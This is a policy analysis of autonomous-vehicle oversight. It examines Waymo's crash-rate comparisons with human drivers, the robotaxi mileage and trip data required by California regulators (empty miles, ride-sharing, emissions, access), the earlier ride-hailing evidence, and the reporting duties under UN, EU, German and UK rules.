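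A harsh test is to compare Waymo's highest injury rate with the institute's lowest human rate. The Waymo rate counts every alleged injury, while the human rate counts only crashes that the police recorded and covers a wider, partly quieter area. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. These figures are rough because the periods differ, but they suggest that the choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage without eliminating it.

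Neither analysis tests freeway driving, so neither can help decide whether the California DMV was right to order Waymo off freeways in November 2026. Time of day probably makes Waymo look worse in a comparison with human drivers. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says that overnight driving, when crash risk is higher, makes up about four times as large a share of its miles as of the average driver's. Weather may make Waymo look better, because the company can pause its service in a storm while many people still have to drive.

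**Minor contacts.** In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo look far worse than it is. Counting only crashes in which a vehicle was towed doesn't solve the problem, because companies often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving, even if it is barely damaged. In Jang's data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Airbag deployment is a better measure of severity because a company's towing policy doesn't affect it.

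A collision between two human drivers counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts every crash involving one of its vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look about 70% worse.

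Both analyses count crashes regardless of who caused them, so their totals can hide the robotaxi's own errors and include crashes that other people caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Insurance claims are another check because they reflect who was held liable. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

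Counting every crash is still the better starting point. A count based on fault could leave out crashes the robotaxi helped cause, such as when it brakes for no reason and is hit from behind.

Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the institute's 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars cause injury. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag result is therefore more convincing evidence than the injury result that Waymo's cars avoid serious impacts.

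The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for asking what happens when robotaxis replace today's driving, but it sets a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would. Nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers directly, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The Swiss Re study offers a partial substitute by comparing Waymo with drivers of newer cars only. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

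### Mileage that a company publishes by choice

Every US-wide crash rate in these studies depends on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily and could stop publishing at any time. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city and by small areas within each city, but not by software version or by whether anyone was in the car.

The California DMV's 2026 rules require companies to report total vehicle miles for both test and commercial fleets, so the state can calculate a basic crash rate for every company with a permit and compare Waymo's published mileage with the mileage it files with the state. For a fair benchmark, the DMV also needs to know how much of the driving was downtown, in the suburbs or on freeways.

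If companies had to report mileage by place, analysts could match the benchmark to where each fleet drives and check how a service performs in a new city. Mileage by road type would let them test freeway driving separately. Without that breakdown, a company could appear to improve just by moving much of its driving onto freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

Mileage by software version would help regulators spot a bad update. Suppose a new version doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over 10 million miles, which is less than a month of Waymo's driving in California, it would cause about 13 injury crashes instead of seven. A regulator that investigated any version with 12 or more injury crashes over that distance would have about a 69% chance of catching this one and only a 4% chance of raising a false alarm over a normal version. The same crashes would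 raise Waymo's lifetime average only from 0.67 to about 0.70, and the bad version would still look much better than human drivers.

Waymo argues that dividing the miles into smaller groups makes the results less certain, and that safety researchers often combine versions, or even manufacturers, when they evaluate a technology. That is fair for judging whether robotaxis have been safer than human drivers overall. But a regulator also has to decide whether the cars on the road today are getting worse, and for that an uncertain early signal is better than a precise average that mostly reflects old software.

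The extra burden should be small, because Waymo says it constantly monitors its mileage and companies already enter the software version on NHTSA's crash form. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential, but the agency could still use it. An early-warning system should detect a doubling in the crash rate after a software update, yet NHTSA's reason for not collecting mileage was that its order is an early-warning system.

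### Operators with few miles or little disclosure

Waymo's results do not show that other companies' cars are safe, because the driving systems, vehicles and operating areas all differ. The institute's sample included 53 incidents involving Zoox, 10 of them possibly reportable to police. Without comparable mileage, Teoh and colleagues could not say whether that was many or few.

Analysts can still compare the types of crash a company has. Jang did this for all the companies that report to NHTSA and found that single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were struck from behind far more often than they struck the vehicle ahead. This held when Jang left out the dominant company, although the interval was much wider.

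These findings describe the mix of crashes, so they cannot show whether a company crashes too often. A fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Differences in how companies fill in the form can also distort such comparisons. For driverless cars, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selected only "none" would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

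Researchers can test safety claims better when they can get mileage data. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised automated vehicles, driverless Waymo cars and driverless Cruise cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Uber drivers are also a closer match for a robotaxi service than the general public is.

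Even full disclosure can't show much about safety when a company has driven very little. Under the DMV's new rules, a company must test an ordinary-sized car for 50,000 miles with a driver aboard before it can get a permit for driverless testing or deployment. If the car had no crashes over those miles, the rule of three would show only that its crash rate was below 60 per million miles, which is about 15 times the human rate for police-reported crashes. An average human driver would also have about an 80% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash. The requirement may help the DMV judge whether a company can run a test programme properly, but it does not provide statistical evidence that the car is safer than a human driver.

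Insurers have to set prices for such companies anyway. They usually use credibility weighting, which combines a company's own crash rate with a rate from similar risks and gives the company's record more weight as its mileage grows. A regulator could do the same, but it would have to decide which risks are similar. If it used Waymo's record as the starting point for Zoox, it would be assuming that the two companies have similar crash rates, which is much of what it wanted to find out.

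## Do trip and mileage reports bear out projected effects on traffic, emissions and access?

Forecasts differ on how driverless fleets will affect cities. In optimistic forecasts, each robotaxi replaces several private cars, frees parking space, runs on electricity, and serves people who can't drive or who live far from a bus stop. In pessimistic ones, cheap rides draw people off buses and empty cars congest the streets. The CPUC built its programme around the optimistic forecasts, and its *Resolution TL-19144* lists cutting greenhouse gases and air pollution, particularly in disadvantaged communities, among the programme's goals.

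The companies' quarterly reports show that Waymo's cars are electric and recently drove nearly half their miles empty. The reports do not show whether robotaxis add to traffic, because that depends on how riders would otherwise have travelled, which no company has to report.

### What the forecasts assume

*Urban Mobility System Upgrade*, an influential 2015 forecast by the International Transport Forum, simulated a day's trips in Lisbon with self-driving cars carrying everyone who had gone by car or bus, between the same places at the same times. When strangers shared the cars and the metro kept running, the city needed only about a tenth as many cars and no on-street parking. Total driving still rose by 6%, partly because the cars also replaced the buses. When each car carried one party at a time and there was no metro, driving rose by 89%.

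The forum also simulated a city where half of car travel stayed in ordinary cars, and driving rose by 30% to 90%. This scenario is a better guide to the next few years than the one in which every private car disappears.

In *The travel and environmental implications of shared autonomous vehicles*, Fagnant and Kockelman (2014) simulated a service that carried about 3.5% of trips in an imaginary grid-based city. Each shared car replaced around eleven private ones, but the fleet drove up to 10% further than private cars would have for the same trips, because the shared cars sometimes drove without passengers.

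Newer models depend on similar assumptions. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) simulated on-demand shuttles in two parts of the Atlanta area and projected that shared automated vehicles could cut total and empty kilometres. In *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026), fares determine where the cars wait. Airport trips pay so well that the simulated operator keeps cars at the airport even though each request involves about two hours of empty vehicle time.

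The effects on traffic, emissions and access depend mainly on how many riders share with strangers, how far the cars drive empty, what a ride costs, and how many rides replace public transport trips. When the CPUC first allowed paid rides, the more than twenty parties to the case agreed that robotaxis would have to pool riders to meet traffic and climate goals, according to *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision*, a Streetsblog California article by Mollie D'Agostino and Prashanth Venkataram of UC Davis.

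### What the CPUC collects

An appendix to the CPUC's 2020 decision lists the required fields. For each ride request, the company reports when and in which census tract the customer made it, whether a car fulfilled it, and if not, why not. For a completed ride, it adds the times of acceptance, pickup and drop-off, the pickup and drop-off tracts, the number of passengers, and the miles driven in each of the three periods. It must also state whether the customer asked for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, agreed to share the ride, actually shared it, and paid.

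The company also files monthly totals, including the hours that cars waited between rides. For each charger, it reports the census tract, the power level, the utility and its electricity rate, and the time and length of every charging session. It answers written questions about its service to disabled people and low-income communities.

Pilot services must file the same records once they exceed 300 trips a quarter. Smaller pilots report only basic data on mileage, waiting, occupancy and wheelchair service, and a company with no trips only signs a statement saying so. The CPUC first proposed a threshold of 300 miles but changed it to trips after companies objected to the burden. In spring 2024, two of the four active pilots exceeded 300 trips. Zoox's pilot provided 36,451 trips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting* (2026), so the exemption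 now covers only very small tests.

The table matches the forecasts' assumptions to the fields that could test them.

| Assumption | CPUC field | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers share rides | Whether the customer agreed to share and did share | Why customers decline |
| Cars drive little without passengers | Miles in Periods 1, 2 and 3 | How much of Period 1 is for charging |
| Rides are cheap | Whether the customer paid | The fare |
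| Cars reach every district and rider | Request, pickup and drop-off tracts, times, reasons for unfulfilled requests | People who never try to book |
| Cars run on clean electricity | Fuel type, electric miles, charging sessions | Emissions of the power plants |
| Riders would otherwise have driven | None | How they would have travelled |
| Households give up cars and need less parking | None | Changes in car ownership |

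The files record whether a ride was paid for but not the fare, a serious gap that the CPUC could easily close. Price affects both how many people switch from the bus and whether poorer residents can use the service at all. Waymo also redacts most trip-level fields, so outsiders have mainly monthly totals to work with.

### Nearly half the miles are empty

The empty-mile share is the part of a fleet's driving done with no passenger on board. If P1, P2 and P3 are the miles driven in the three periods, it is:

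(P1 + P2) / (P1 + P2 + P3)

According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's vehicles drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. The vehicles were empty for the other 29.2 million miles, about 47% of the total.

The total appears to cover only passenger service; if it included test driving, that share would be misleading. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up the three periods from August 2023 to December 2025 and got 86.3 million miles. Platform Aeronaut's table of the same filings gives 24.7 million for the last three months of 2025. The difference is 61.5 million, which leaves no room for separate test miles. Companies report test miles to the California DMV, as in its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026).

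Period 1 could still include some driving outside normal service, depending on the definition. The 2020 appendix defines Period 1 miles as all driving since the last trip that is neither with a passenger nor on the way to one. The CPUC's 2024 decision describes Period 1 as time when the car is available and waiting for a match. Driving to a depot while offline fits the first definition but arguably not the second, so a company could lower its reported share of empty miles by switching to the second.

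In an early filing, for May 2022, Waymo reported about 256,000 miles in Period 1, when vehicles are waiting for a ride request, but only 4,118 trips. Its empty-mile share was 95%. According to the CPUC's reporting page, Waymo corrected its pilot reports from around that time because they had included testing and employee rides. The 2022 deployment figures may also include some similar driving.

Regulators can now check for miles missing from a company's passenger-service reports. The California DMV's *Vehicle Miles Traveled Reporting Template* collects each vehicle's mileage, monthly for testing and quarterly for commercial service. Staff could find the missing miles by subtracting the miles reported for the CPUC's three periods from the DMV's commercial total.

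Adding the filings up to September 2026 brings Waymo's California total to about 174 million miles, 45% of them empty. The quarterly figures below come from Platform Aeronaut's table and, for the latest quarter, from Hubbard.

| Quarter | Total miles | Empty-mile share | Miles per ride with no ride assigned | Miles per ride to the pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 17.0 million | 43.8% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
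| Q4 2025 | 24.7 million | 43.8% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 26.4 million | 43.1% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 28.1 million | 41.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Q3 2026 | 33.3 million | 47.9% | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Until the summer of 2026, Waymo seemed to be getting more efficient as it grew. Abdelhalim found that its cars carried passengers for only 36% of their miles in the first month of commercial service, compared with 55% to 57% from mid-2025. Empty driving per ride fell from 5.1 miles to about 2.8. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose to 3.9, even though rides fell by 3%.

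Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or that it had not yet recovered from a pause in freeway driving. A surplus of cars would explain the extra miles with no ride assigned. But a surplus alone should have shortened the drive to each pickup, because a free car would usually be closer. That drive got longer, which suggests that Waymo had also spread its cars more thinly or that routes had become less direct.

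Driving to recharge also adds empty miles. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) describes how Waymo has relied mostly on one depot in the southeast of its San Francisco service area. When a car with a low battery drops someone off in the Sunset District, it has to cross much of the city to recharge. A second depot might reduce that driving, while better prediction of demand would reduce the miles spent looking for the next rider. The CPUC should split Period 1 into charging, maintenance and repositioning so that it can tell which of these a company needs to reduce.

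In Fagnant and Kockelman's simulation, the fleet drove up to 10% further than the trips required, while Waymo's cars drove 92% further in the third quarter. Waymo's 48% share is not much worse than that of ordinary ride-hailing, in which drivers cover more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger, according to research that Abdelhalim cites.

The transport writer David Zipper told Streetsblog California (2026) that these empty miles seem to counteract robotaxi companies' safety claims. The empty miles do weaken those claims. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than its human benchmark, but if only 52% of its miles carry passengers, the reduction per mile of useful travel is about 65%. This rough estimate applies California's empty-mile share to crash data from all of Waymo's cities, but it still leaves a large safety advantage.

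### Are riders sharing?

Passenger-miles measure how much travel a service provides. Three people riding five miles together add 15 passenger-miles (Our World in Data, 2025), and empty driving adds none. Dividing passenger-miles by all the miles a fleet drives shows how much travel it provides for the road space it uses.

In the first quarter of 2026, Waymo provided 0.69 passenger-miles for every mile its cars drove. Private cars in the United States carry roughly one and a half people on average, including the driver. At these rates, moving a typical car trip into a Waymo more than doubles the driving needed.

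In the second quarter the figure rose to 0.90, but most of that improvement is suspect. Waymo's average number of passengers per ride fell gradually from 1.44 in August 2025 to 1.26 in March 2026, then rose to 1.56 in April. Riders are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in a month. A change in how Waymo counts passengers is a more likely explanation, and CPUC staff should ask about it before anyone uses the new figures to judge the service.

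Abdelhalim takes an average of about 1.4 passengers as a sign that people rarely share rides, but this is weak evidence because a couple going out to dinner counts as two passengers even if they share the ride with no strangers. The CPUC's field on shared rides would measure sharing directly. The commission may also need to say more about what it expects, since its new rulemaking covers shared service (CPUC, 2025).

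### Emissions

Every passenger-service mile in Waymo's recent filings was electric, so its cars produced no exhaust. The power plants that supply their electricity do produce emissions, and empty driving raises those emissions for each mile driven with a passenger.

Suppose a robotaxi uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours per mile and generating each kilowatt-hour emits 200 grams of carbon dioxide, roughly typical of California's grid. The car then causes 80 grams of emissions per mile. With 47.9% of miles empty, that becomes about 154 grams for each mile with a passenger, compared with about 400 grams per mile for an average petrol car.

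A ride that replaces a petrol car trip cuts emissions by about 60%, even counting the miles driven empty. A ride that replaces a walk, or a trip on a bus that would have run anyway, adds 154 grams of emissions per mile. If these were the only two kinds of ride, at least 38% of the service's passenger-carrying miles would have to replace petrol car travel for it to reduce emissions. This estimate leaves out the emissions from building the cars and the savings when households give up a car.

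The charging records can improve the estimate because an analyst could match each session to the grid's emissions at that hour. California's grid is cleaner at midday, when solar power is plentiful, than in the evening.

Under California's Clean Miles Standard, whose text is on Justia, ride-hailing companies already report their total miles, average occupancy and grams of carbon dioxide per passenger-mile. The CPUC's July 2026 proposal, *Decision on Phase 2 Issues for the Clean Miles Standard Program*, has a section on autonomous passenger carriers. Measuring robotaxi emissions per passenger-mile would give operators a reason to reduce empty driving, which a count of electric miles does not.

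### Who gets a ride

Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of about 3.9 million ride requests in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*. That left roughly 175,000 requests unfulfilled. In the same data, the fulfillment rate stayed between 95.0% and 95.9% all year.

A high average can hide poor service in particular districts. If a tenth of requests came from outlying areas and Waymo fulfilled only 70% of them, it could still reach 95.5% overall by fulfilling about 98% of the rest. The CPUC can check for this because it knows the census tract of every request, but the public files don't include that information. Hubbard reports that the latest filing lists 6,298 tracts, up from 1,796. Because Waymo redacts the number of trips in each tract, the larger figure shows where it may operate but reveals little about where it picks people up.

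Fulfilment rates also depend on who requests a trip. If someone opens the app, sees a 25-minute wait and closes it, the operator may not record a request, and people without smartphones don't appear in the data at all. An agency would need to survey residents to count them.

"Waiting time" in the CPUC's monthly totals means how long cars wait for riders. Waymo's cars waited about 17 minutes per ride in June 2026, which means around 530 cars were between rides at any moment. This matters for parking, although the totals do not show where the cars were. To find out how long riders wait, an analyst has to subtract the request time from the pickup time in each trip record. The waits for the slowest tenth of pickups in each district would reveal more about access than the average wait.

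Each company reports how many wheelchair-accessible vehicles it has, how many rides customers requested in them, how many it provided, and how many it could not provide because no such vehicle was available. In 2020, SFMTA welcomed the CPUC's clarification that "accessible rides" in pilot reports means rides in these vehicles. The definition makes the count clear but leaves out blind and deaf riders, whose experience companies describe only in their written answers.

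The count of wheelchair requests can also be misleading, because if customers know that accessible vehicles are scarce, they stop asking and the number of unmet requests falls. A better test would compare waiting times and fulfilment rates for wheelchair and other requests in the same tract and hour, alongside a survey of disabled residents that includes people who don't use the service.

The California Public Utilities Commission has not set a standard for how well companies must serve disabled passengers. Its 2020 decision only told companies to describe how they would serve them. In 2024 the commission said it wanted to determine whether disabled people had equal access. Waymo argued that it should first be allowed to present evidence, and the commission agreed that staff could conduct fact-finding investigations.

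When Waymo sought to expand across California in 2026, the 29 supportive responses included letters from the National Federation of the Blind of California and San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind. Under Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, riders can sound the car's horn to help them find it. The letters and the horn feature are good reasons to think the service helps some blind people, but they don't show how many it helps or how well it works for wheelchair users. The California Public Utilities Commission's staff approved the expansion without having to decide whether the existing service had improved access or affected traffic.

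### What happened with ride-hailing

Cities heard similar projections about Uber and Lyft. In a 2016 talk called "Uber's plan to get more people into fewer cars", Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, argued that software would match strangers going the same way, so that fewer vehicles could move more people.

San Francisco could not check the projected effects against ride-hailing companies' trip records, because the companies filed those records confidentially with the California Public Utilities Commission and the city had no copy. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority instead worked with researchers at Northeastern University, who had collected the positions of available cars shown in the companies' apps. When a car disappeared from the app and reappeared somewhere else, the researchers inferred that it had carried a passenger. The authority's 2017 report, *TNCs Today*,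 estimated that ride-hailing cars made about 170,000 trips within the city on a typical weekday, or 15% of all vehicle trips there.

*Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt et al., 2019) compares traffic in San Francisco in 2010, when ride-hailing barely existed, with traffic in 2016. Weekday delay rose by 62% over the period. The researchers used a travel model to estimate that population and job growth and changes to the roads would have raised it by 22% without ride-hailing. Uber and Lyft objected that this kind of analysis left out tourism and the growth in deliveries. The criticism is reasonable, but those factors would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

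Data from the companies later supported the main conclusion. In 2019, Uber and Lyft released an analysis they had commissioned from the consultancy Fehr & Peers. It found that their cars accounted for about 13% of all driving in San Francisco County. In the six regions it covered, only 54% to 62% of ride-hailing miles had a passenger on board.

The CPUC eventually released trip records as well. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), a study of ride-hailing dispatch, uses the 2019 records and reports about 170,000 completed trips a day in San Francisco. The years differ, so this is only a rough check on the earlier estimate, but it suggests that the researchers got the scale about right without the companies' help.

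The 2017 report's estimates were further off on empty driving, which it put at about a fifth of ride-hailing miles, roughly half the share that the companies' own data later implied. An outsider can infer a trip when a car disappears from the app, but has more trouble following a driver who switches between apps or goes home to another city. California has required robotaxi operators to report empty driving since paid service began.

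### How much driving is new?

Net added driving is the fleet's total mileage minus the car miles that its riders would otherwise have caused:

Net added miles = (P1 + P2 + P3) − car miles replaced

An autonomous trip that replaces a private car ride of the same length removes one car mile for each mile with a passenger. A trip that replaces ride-hailing removes more, because the ride-hailing car would also have driven empty. If 40% of ride-hailing miles are empty, each mile with a passenger removes 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, ride-hailing miles. A trip removes no car miles if it replaces a walk or a journey on a bus that runs anyway, or if the rider would not otherwise have travelled.

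The table applies this to Waymo's California mileage. In the mixed case, which uses illustrative shares, 40% of passenger-carrying miles replace private cars, 30% replace ride-hailing, and 30% replace public transport, walking or staying at home.

| How riders would have travelled | Net added miles, Q2 2026 | Net added miles, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All by ride-hailing | 0.5 million | 4.4 million |
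| All by private car | 11.6 million | 16.0 million |
| Mixed case | 13.2 million | 17.7 million |
| All by public transport, on foot or not at all | 28.1 million | 33.3 million |

The mileage report is therefore consistent with either almost no new driving in the second quarter or 28 million miles of it. How riders would otherwise have travelled affects the estimate more than the share of miles driven empty. In the third quarter, assuming that 10% of passenger-carrying miles replaced public transport rather than private-car travel would add 1.7 million miles of new driving.

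How much extra driving adds to congestion depends on where and when it happens. An empty car is more likely to delay other traffic downtown at 5 p.m. than in a quiet suburb at 3 a.m. The CPUC's monthly totals do not distinguish between these cases, and even its trip records give the tract where a ride began or ended, not the route the empty car took. The calculation also leaves out the time private drivers spend looking for parking, and including it would slightly favour robotaxis.

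### Surveys, counts and comparison areas

Rider surveys are the most direct way to find out what a service replaces. In *Disruptive Transportation*, Clewlow and Mishra (2017) surveyed people in seven large US metropolitan areas and estimated that, without ride-hailing, 49% to 61% of ride-hailing trips would have been made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, or not made at all. The mixed case in the table is too optimistic if robotaxi riders are similar, but too pessimistic if many of them are switching from Uber, as they may be.

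A regulator could settle much of this by requiring operators to send a short survey to a random sample of riders soon after their trips. An outside body should draw the sample so that the company can't choose satisfied customers or favorable trips. With about 1,070 responses, the estimated share for each answer would be accurate to within 3 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider if longer rides get more weight, as they should in a mileage calculation.

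The survey also has to ask about car ownership. Someone who sold a car because of Waymo might truthfully answer that they would otherwise take the bus today, when without Waymo they would still be driving. Over several years, accounting for these sales could change an apparent increase in traffic into a decrease. Asking about ownership would also test the claim about fewer cars and less parking, which could otherwise be tested only by comparing vehicle registrations in places with and without the service.

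Surveys depend on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done, so cities also need street measurements such as traffic volumes, average speeds, bus running times and the number of people boarding each route. An analyst would then compare changes in the service area with changes in similar areas without robotaxis. If speeds fell by 5% in the service area and 3% in the comparison areas, the estimated effect of robotaxis would be a fall of 2 percentage points. This assumes that speeds in both would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. That condition is hard to meet because companies tend to start in busy districts where traffic is already changing.

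Studies of how ride-hailing affects public transport use have reached different conclusions. *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?* (Hall, Palsson and Price, 2018) used differences in when Uber entered US cities to estimate its effect, and found that Uber raised public transport use by about 5% at the average agency after two years. *Understanding the Recent Transit Ridership Decline in Major US Cities* (Graehler, Mucci and Erhardt, 2019) found that bus ridership fell by a further 1.7% for each year after ride-hailing arrived. An average across cities can also hide a gain on a suburban rail line and a loss on a downtown bus, which is another reason to count passengers route by route.

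There may have been too few robotaxis so far to produce a clear signal. The SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* reports 400,731 robotaxi trips in San Francisco in December 2024, or about 13,000 a day. That is less than a tenth of the ride-hailing traffic the authority measured eight years earlier.

The newest evidence on robotaxis is relevant to this question but does not answer it. Abdelhalim measured how far Waymo's cars drove, but not whether they slowed other traffic. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data from Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings, showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less since Waymo arrived. Riders may have switched from Uber and Lyft to Waymo, which would add relatively little driving, but lower fares or more people driving for Uber could also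 explain the data. A comparison with cities that Waymo had not entered would help to separate these explanations.

Waymo's gradual expansion into Sacramento and San Diego gives California a good opportunity to compare districts that have the service with those that don't yet. San Diego's transit agency is already worried about stalled robotaxis, so it has a reason to record its running times. It needs to start before the service grows large, because it can't collect that baseline later.

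## How do other countries write the reporting duty?

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which do not explicitly cover fully driverless cars (Ahsan, Al Hasan et al., 2026, *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*). NHTSA therefore learns about a driving system largely from its crashes. The European Union and many other places use type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer's reports help the authority judge whether it was right to approve them.

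### The new United Nations rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two versions because governments belong to two different treaties.

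UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU countries, recognize one another's approvals. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified members on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object. A member can still choose not to apply it.

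Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that the United States and China have joined. It does not change any country's law by itself. Each member is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give a written reason if it decides it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley expects the text to influence American regulators, but thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy it into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

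Both versions depend less on tests with fixed pass marks than on the safety case and on what happens after launch. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group made this point to the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the sessions. To get approval, a manufacturer sets out the hazards it has found and argues, with evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Under the rules for in-service monitoring and reporting, it must then monitor its cars after launch, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to correct its list of hazards.

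Manufacturers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They must send a notice soon after the most serious events and periodic reports on longer-term performance. A separate guidance document contains the reporting templates and the thresholds for a critical occurrence. Its drafters sent a version to the UNECE forum's November 2026 session, so authorities have had little time to prepare.

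A manufacturer's safety case might assume that a remote worker will answer a car's request for help within 15 seconds, even when many requests arrive at once. A blackout like San Francisco's would prove that assumption wrong. California's regulators received a count of long stops but had no promised response time to compare it with. An authority that had approved the safety case could ask why the assumption failed and what else depended on it. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar aim for monitoring, which is to give an early indication that a system is departing from its approved behaviour.

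A reporting rule triggered only by the severity of single events could miss a fleet-level failure, because each stopped car might look minor on its own. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amending the UN rules to require an emergency recovery plan for such failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

*In use monitoring of AVs*, a study by the British transport research company TRL, recommended that companies immediately report any event showing that their safety case no longer held, and periodically report other monitoring data. This rule would cover a near miss that disproved an important claim in the safety case. Its weakness is that a company would have to decide that its own safety case had failed, much as companies in California used to decide which disengagements had been necessary for safety.

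### The European Union and Germany

The EU has had reporting rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer seeking approval has to show that its system is free of unreasonable safety risks to passengers and other road users, as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes. According to its preamble on EUR-Lex, the regulation must also specify which data from vehicles in use the manufacturer reports to the approval authorities.

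An annex sets three deadlines. The manufacturer must notify the authorities and the European Commission of a critical occurrence without delay. A critical occurrence is a collision with the system engaged in which somebody needs medical attention, an airbag opens, or the damage exceeds a threshold. The manufacturer has a month to report certain other safety problems that it needs to fix. Every year it must report to the authority that granted the approval, showing that the system's performance is consistent with the assessment made before launch.

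The first of these duties resembles NHTSA's crash order, but the American order has no equivalent of the yearly comparison, so a company can file every NHTSA report on time without having to explain whether its cars are performing as it predicted.

Europe has had few chances to test its system. The EU caps approvals at 1,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, according to *Automated Mobility* (2026), a position paper from UITP, the international public transport association. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described the assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The EU-funded CERTAIN project is trying to build a working version.

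EU approval covers the vehicle, so the manufacturer's reporting duty does not cover how many miles the cars drive empty or how long wheelchair users wait. A city or country that wants those figures has to ask for them through its own permits or contracts. Member countries regulate the services that use the vehicle, but only three had comprehensive laws for automated services in July 2025, according to UITP.

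Germany puts its main data duty on the vehicle's keeper, which for a robotaxi would normally be the company running the service. Under section 1g of the German Road Traffic Act, the keeper must store data at four kinds of event:

- an intervention by the "technical supervision", the person who oversees the vehicle remotely
- a conflict with other traffic, including a crash or near miss
- an unplanned lane change or swerve
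- a disruption to normal operation

The stored data cover 13 items, including the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, the software version, the weather, the quality of the data connection, and any commands sent to the vehicle from outside. The manufacturer has to build the vehicle so that the keeper can store all this.

These triggers are broad. If a remote worker helps a car past a dark traffic signal, the keeper must store the data no matter how long the car waited, whereas the CPUC asks for an individual report only after a two-minute wait. The record of the data connection would also help an investigator determine whether the worker or the network caused a delay.

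But the keeper has to send the data only when the Federal Motor Transport Authority asks for data it needs to do its job. This keeps the volume of data manageable, but the authority has to learn of an event from another source, as the California DMV did after the Cruise crash. With a short automatic notice of each stored event, without the detailed data, the German authority would know when to ask.

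### The United Kingdom's criminal penalties

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* places duties on two kinds of company. The "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and will usually be the vehicle's manufacturer or developer, according to a guide to the Act by the law firm CMS. The "licensed no-user-in-charge operator" must detect and respond to problems on journeys with nobody in charge of the vehicle. One company can fill both roles. If the roles are split between two companies, the government can ask each for the data it holds.

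The transport secretary can require both to collect information and share it with public authorities or with private businesses such as insurers. The secretary must state the purpose of any such requirement. The secretary can also send an information notice with a deadline, or an interview notice that obliges a company to bring someone in to answer questions. An interview notice can name a former employee who now lives abroad, and the company must take all reasonable steps to bring that person in. If a company ignores a notice, or the matter is too urgent to wait for one, a court can issue a warrant to search its premises.

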